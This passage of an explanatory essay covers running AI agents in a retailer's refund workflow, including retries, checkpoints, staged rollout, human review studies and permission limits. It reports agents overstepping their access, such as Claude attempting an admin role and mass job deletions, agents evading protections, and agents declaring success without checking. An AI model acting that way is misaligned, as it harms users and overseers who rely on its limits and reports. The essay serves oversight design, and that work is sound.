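Engineers solve this by making the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness attaches a unique label to the payment, such as "order 4471, refund 1", and the payment system records the labels it has processed. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The harness should create the label once, save it before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry. If the model made up a new label each time, the system could pay twice. The payment system should also refuse a known label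 that arrives with a different amount, because that is a new decision rather than a retry.

A checkpoint is a saved record of the work so far. If the agent crashes at step seven of eight, the harness can restart from the last checkpoint instead of looking up the order and questioning the customer again. To make restarting safe, the harness should record each action before attempting it and the result afterwards. If an action has no recorded result, the harness can check with the payment system whether it went through before continuing.

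Checkpoints also help after a mistake, if the harness returns to one saved before it happened. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order at step two, restarting from step six would preserve the error. Going back to step one also removes the wrong order from the prompt, which helps because models tend to make more errors when their history already contains some.

The harness must also reverse any outside effects, since restoring the agent's notes doesn't bring back the money. Databases make this easy for changes grouped in a single transaction, which take effect together or not at all. The database can cancel all of them until the transaction is final. After that, the retailer needs a second action to offset the first, such as removing store credit the agent added by mistake. That action can fail too, so it needs its own label and record.

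Some actions can't be reliably undone. The customer may already have spent the money, and nobody can unsend an email that promised it. The retailer should put those steps last, after the lookups, votes and checks. It can also hold each payment for a few hours, so that if someone finds an error in that time, it can cancel the payment instead of disputing it with the customer.

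## Running agents in live workflows

Votes, checks and safe retries can protect any refund, but each costs money or makes a customer wait. A retailer planning its agent therefore needs to know where errors do the most damage. Software engineers start with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of work a system will receive and how often each occurs. The retailer can add what an error costs:

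| Kind of request | Per week | Failures | Cost per failure | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, ordinary item | 850 | 17 | $40 | $680 |
| Routine, expensive item | 50 | 1 | $600 | $600 |
| Split order | 40 | 16 | $60 | $960 |
| Gift or store credit | 50 | 20 | $30 | $600 |
| Disputed delivery of an expensive item | 10 | 4 | $900 | $3,600 |
| All | 1,000 | 58 | | $6,440 |

With these invented costs, delivery disputes make up one request in a hundred but cause 56% of the loss. If the retailer sends all ten disputes to staff, and staff get them right, failures fall only from 58 to 54, but the loss falls by more than half. The list leaves out kinds of request that haven't come up yet, though the number of kinds seen only once gives a rough idea of how many there are.

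### Fixed steps and free action

The retailer also has to decide how much freedom to give the agent. In a fixed workflow, an ordinary program chooses each step and calls the model only for tasks that need it, such as reading the customer's message. In the free loop described at the start, the model chooses every step.

Suppose the model's errors on unusual requests are spread evenly over eight steps, and a program handles five of them without error. The success rate on these requests then rises from 60% to 83% (0.938³). If most errors instead come from one weak step, such as noticing the second parcel, the retailer should put that step into code first, which is easy when the program only has to count parcels. However, a fixed workflow can't handle requests its designers didn't foresee, so it needs a way to pass them to a freer agent or to staff.

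Most companies seem to prefer agents that follow fixed steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and can decide how to proceed only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and that agent ran in an isolated copy of the environment with strict automated checks. In the survey, whose main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

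The interviewees said they were deliberately giving up capability to gain control. But the study covered only systems that had reached users, so it can't show that freer agents would have failed more often. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

### Written procedures

The retailer usually can't change what a commercial model learned in training, but it can put much of the missing knowledge in the prompt. The harness can supply documents containing facts and rules, such as the gift policy, along with written procedures for doing the job. For a split order, the procedure might be to compare the contents of each parcel with the order and refund only the missing items.

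*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such procedures help. It paired each of 87 tasks in eight fields with "skills", folders of expert-written instructions that can also include scripts and examples. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the skills, three times per task. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

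The gain from skills was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think skills help most where pre-training contained few examples of the relevant procedure. That fits premise 1 of the ceiling argument, but they didn't measure what pre-training contained. Finance had the lowest success rate without skills, at 19.1%, and gained only 14.2 points.

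The average gain is probably too high to expect in other work, because the team rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The team also didn't test whether an equal amount of other text would have helped. Half of the attempts failed even with skills.

Compact and standard-length skills raised the success rate by 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7, although these groups covered different tasks. With skills, the success rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points (four runs out of 54), so chance could explain many of the declines. But recordings of the runs also showed that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better one that the model would otherwise have used. The retailer's procedure for split orders should therefore be short and list the cases where it doesn't apply.

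Agents did worse when they had to write the skills themselves than when they had no skills at all. In the three combinations Li and colleagues tested this way, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower. Writing the skills took effort away from the task, and some of the skills contained errors stated as fact or were never opened. An experienced clerk should therefore write the refund procedures, or at least check them.

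### Exploring before acting

An agent can also learn about unfamiliar software by trying it out. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, let models explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task and then summarise their findings. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with and without those summaries. The team also listed the places, objects and rules a good explorer should find, and measured the share each model found.

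| Explorer | Share found | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after RL on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Thorough exploration helped, but shallow exploration did slight harm. RL on tasks alone made the small model explore less, presumably because it received no reward for exploring.

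In about a sixth of Qwen3-4B's training attempts, Ye and colleagues gave it a separate reward for exploring. The trained model succeeded on 77.2% of tasks when it started work immediately and 79.5% when it explored first. With ordinary RL, it succeeded on 73.9% when it started immediately and 73.5% when it explored first. Training to explore therefore helped even when the agent didn't explore before starting a task.

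The retailer could let a strong model explore a copy of its order software, have a clerk correct the model's notes, and give them to the refund agent. This might reveal that a second screen lists extra parcels, but it wouldn't uncover an unwritten rule about loyal customers. In the experiment, a small model carried out the tasks in simulated worlds, so the gain in real office software could be quite different.

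### Fine-tuning on the firm's own cases

The retailer could also fine-tune a model on its records, which grow by about 5,200 unusual requests a year. Few companies do this. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients. One used models trained with RL. Teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

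Fine-tuning also makes rules harder to change. A manager can edit the gift policy in a document within minutes, but a model that has learned from thousands of card refunds may keep issuing them after the edit. The model may also learn the staff's mistakes from the records. Narrow training can weaken skills it leaves out, as the transfer experiments showed. The retailer should probably start with documents and procedures. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a common, stable kind of request that the agent still gets wrong when it has all the information a clerk would have.

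### Releasing the agent in stages

After testing the agent on past requests, the retailer can run it in the background on live ones. The agent proposes a refund, staff decide without relying on the proposal, and the retailer compares the two. This phase can't show whether customers would misunderstand the agent's replies, because customers never see them. The trade publication LeadDev recommends a similar advisory phase for agents that repair software systems, followed by a phase of shared decisions. The refund agent could next pay routine refunds under $50 by itself, then take on larger amounts and other kinds of request as its results allow.

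Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent leaves testing. It argues that the thresholds should be higher when no person approves the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without human approval.

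Suppose reviewers check 300 of the refund agent's proposals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^300.

This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

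The result holds only for the mix of requests in the sample. A random 300 would include about 30 unusual requests, and finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate on unusual requests is below 9.5%. To show that it is below 1%, the retailer has to review 300 unusual requests and find no errors. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the true rate is below about 2%.

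### When the work changes

If unusual requests double to 200 a week after the agent goes live, and the total stays at 1,000, weekly failures rise from 58 to 96 even though the agent hasn't changed.

Reviewing 100 random requests a week would barely reveal this. The expected number of errors in the sample rises from about six to about ten, and chance alone often moves the count by two or three. Counting the unusual requests works much better, because their number normally varies by about ten from week to week and a jump of 100 is unmistakable. A program can do most of the counting from the number of parcels and the method of payment, without anyone judging the refunds.

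The retailer can also review a larger share of the unusual requests. A random sample of 100 requests includes only about ten unusual ones, which gives a standard error of 15 points on the agent's success rate for that group. Reviewing 50 routine and 50 unusual requests reduces this to 7 points. To estimate the overall failure rate, the retailer then weights each group's failure rate by its share of the week's requests.

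The agent can also change when the model's developer releases a new version. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. Before switching, the retailer should rerun its tests, including those with requests that the current version gets right.

### Closing a case without checking it

The retailer can't learn what to repair from success rates alone. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 310 recorded runs in which agents looked for the causes of computer outages in realistic test systems. They labelled each run with any of 14 kinds of failure that occurred in it.

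| Model | Average recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The strongest predictor of failure across the models was incorrect verification, or declaring success without properly checking the result. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Kimi K2 often stopped too early or didn't recognise when it had finished.

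Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alarm, before a run can end. The refund harness could keep each case open until the payment system shows the right amount refunded to the right card. They also report earlier experiments in which rewriting prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes such as enforced stopping rules improved it by up to 53%.

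The link between poor verification and failure is partly circular, since an agent that finishes with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to verify it. The article also lists incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. The article is good evidence that agents often skip the final check, but weaker evidence that adding one would fix most failures. Even with a final check, an agent that misses a cause may not know what to check for.

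### Limiting what a mistake can do

Permissions can limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two near misses inside the company. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

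An automated classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked both attempts. An account without permission to grant administrative roles or delete other people's jobs would have stopped them even if the classifier had missed the danger. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed set such limits. One agent can read the live system but only writes reports for engineers, and another has the same access rights as the person using it.

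The payment system should enforce refund limits, because a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt. The system could reject any refund above the price paid, hold any over $200 for staff to review, and stop issuing refunds once they total $8,000 in a day. Normal refunds average $40 and total about $5,700 a day, so the daily limit would rarely block them. If the agent repeated a mistake overnight, the loss could not exceed $8,000.

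### How well people catch agents' errors

Many agents ask a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic tested how well this works with 1,053 paid testers, who used its coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

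Anthropic was arguing for making the classifier the new default, and its comparison omits how many safe commands each method would block. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But habit seems to affect real users too, since they approve 97% of such requests. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. So how often the agent asks seems to matter, as well as what it asks about.

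Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the request for approval gave the user too little information.

People approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see the history behind an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the next step, compared with 32.5% when they had the user's original instructions and a full log.

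Even a careful review can miss errors that cause no visible problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants fixed these defects in 28% of tasks in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

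Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to make a repair. Programming skill also seemed to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

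The agent's proposal can also influence the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from around 80% to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. The retailer could have clerks decide a sample of refunds before they see the agent's answer.

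Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, and a majority vote would also do worse on requests that the agent usually gets wrong.

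The refund agent gets 5.8% of its decisions wrong overall, but 40% wrong on unusual requests. Reviewing only the unusual requests should therefore make errors easier to notice. It also saves time, since checking all 1,000 requests for two minutes each takes 33 hours a week, while checking the 100 unusual ones for six minutes each takes 10. If reviewers catch half of the agent's errors on unusual requests (d = 50% in the ceiling formula), failures on those requests fall from 40 to 20.

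How much human review an agent needs also depends on how well it ranks its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

The retailer can measure d for its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If clerks catch 9 of 20 planted refunds, they catch 45% of such errors, give or take 11 points. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, since an $8,000 refund for a kettle would be too easy to spot.

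It is uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) is a rare example from live work, in which a person worked with several agents on three X-ray experiments. The person detected 12% of one group of agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. But the agents also corrected themselves and each other, so errors the person didn't detect may still have been corrected.

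### Agents as first responders

When a refund system breaks at night, an on-call engineer has to get up and fix it. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should take over this duty. An agent would investigate each alarm, fix what it could, and wake a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has founded a company on this idea. In *Claude on call*, Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for failures in its own software testing. One night, an on-call engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and Claude found that they had disappeared after a setting was changed that morning.

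In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to resolve many ordinary incidents but worries about the rest. Automation that can handle a wide range of situations has to be complex, which makes it harder for people to understand when it goes wrong. He fears an incident in which the agent doesn't recognise that it can't fix the problem, tries a repair, makes matters worse and tries again. Engineers then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes.

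The main disagreement is whether the agent will call for help in time, which is the question in premise 3. Current agents are fairly good at noticing that they lack a tool or a fact, but it is harder for them to notice that a plausible repair hasn't worked. The agents in the IBM and Berkeley study often declared success without checking, which supports Hochstein. However, neither author compares incidents with and without agents, and engineers also make some outages worse.

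Average repair times won't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides are mostly talking about different incidents. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year that take engineers an hour each, and an agent cuts 99 of them to ten minutes. That saves 82.5 hours, so the remaining incident would have to last about three and a half days to cancel the gain. That could be a good trade for the retailer but a terrible one for a hospital or a power grid, where one long failure can do far more harm than a hundred short ones.

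Strict limits would make Hochstein's scenario less likely. The harness could stop the agent after two failed repairs, freeze payments, and call an engineer, who would receive a record of every change. These limits must be outside the agent's control. Hochstein points to security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals by getting around protections in ways their developers hadn't expected. Engineers also need a switch that immediately cuts off the agent's access, and enough practice on ordinary incidents to know what to do after using it.
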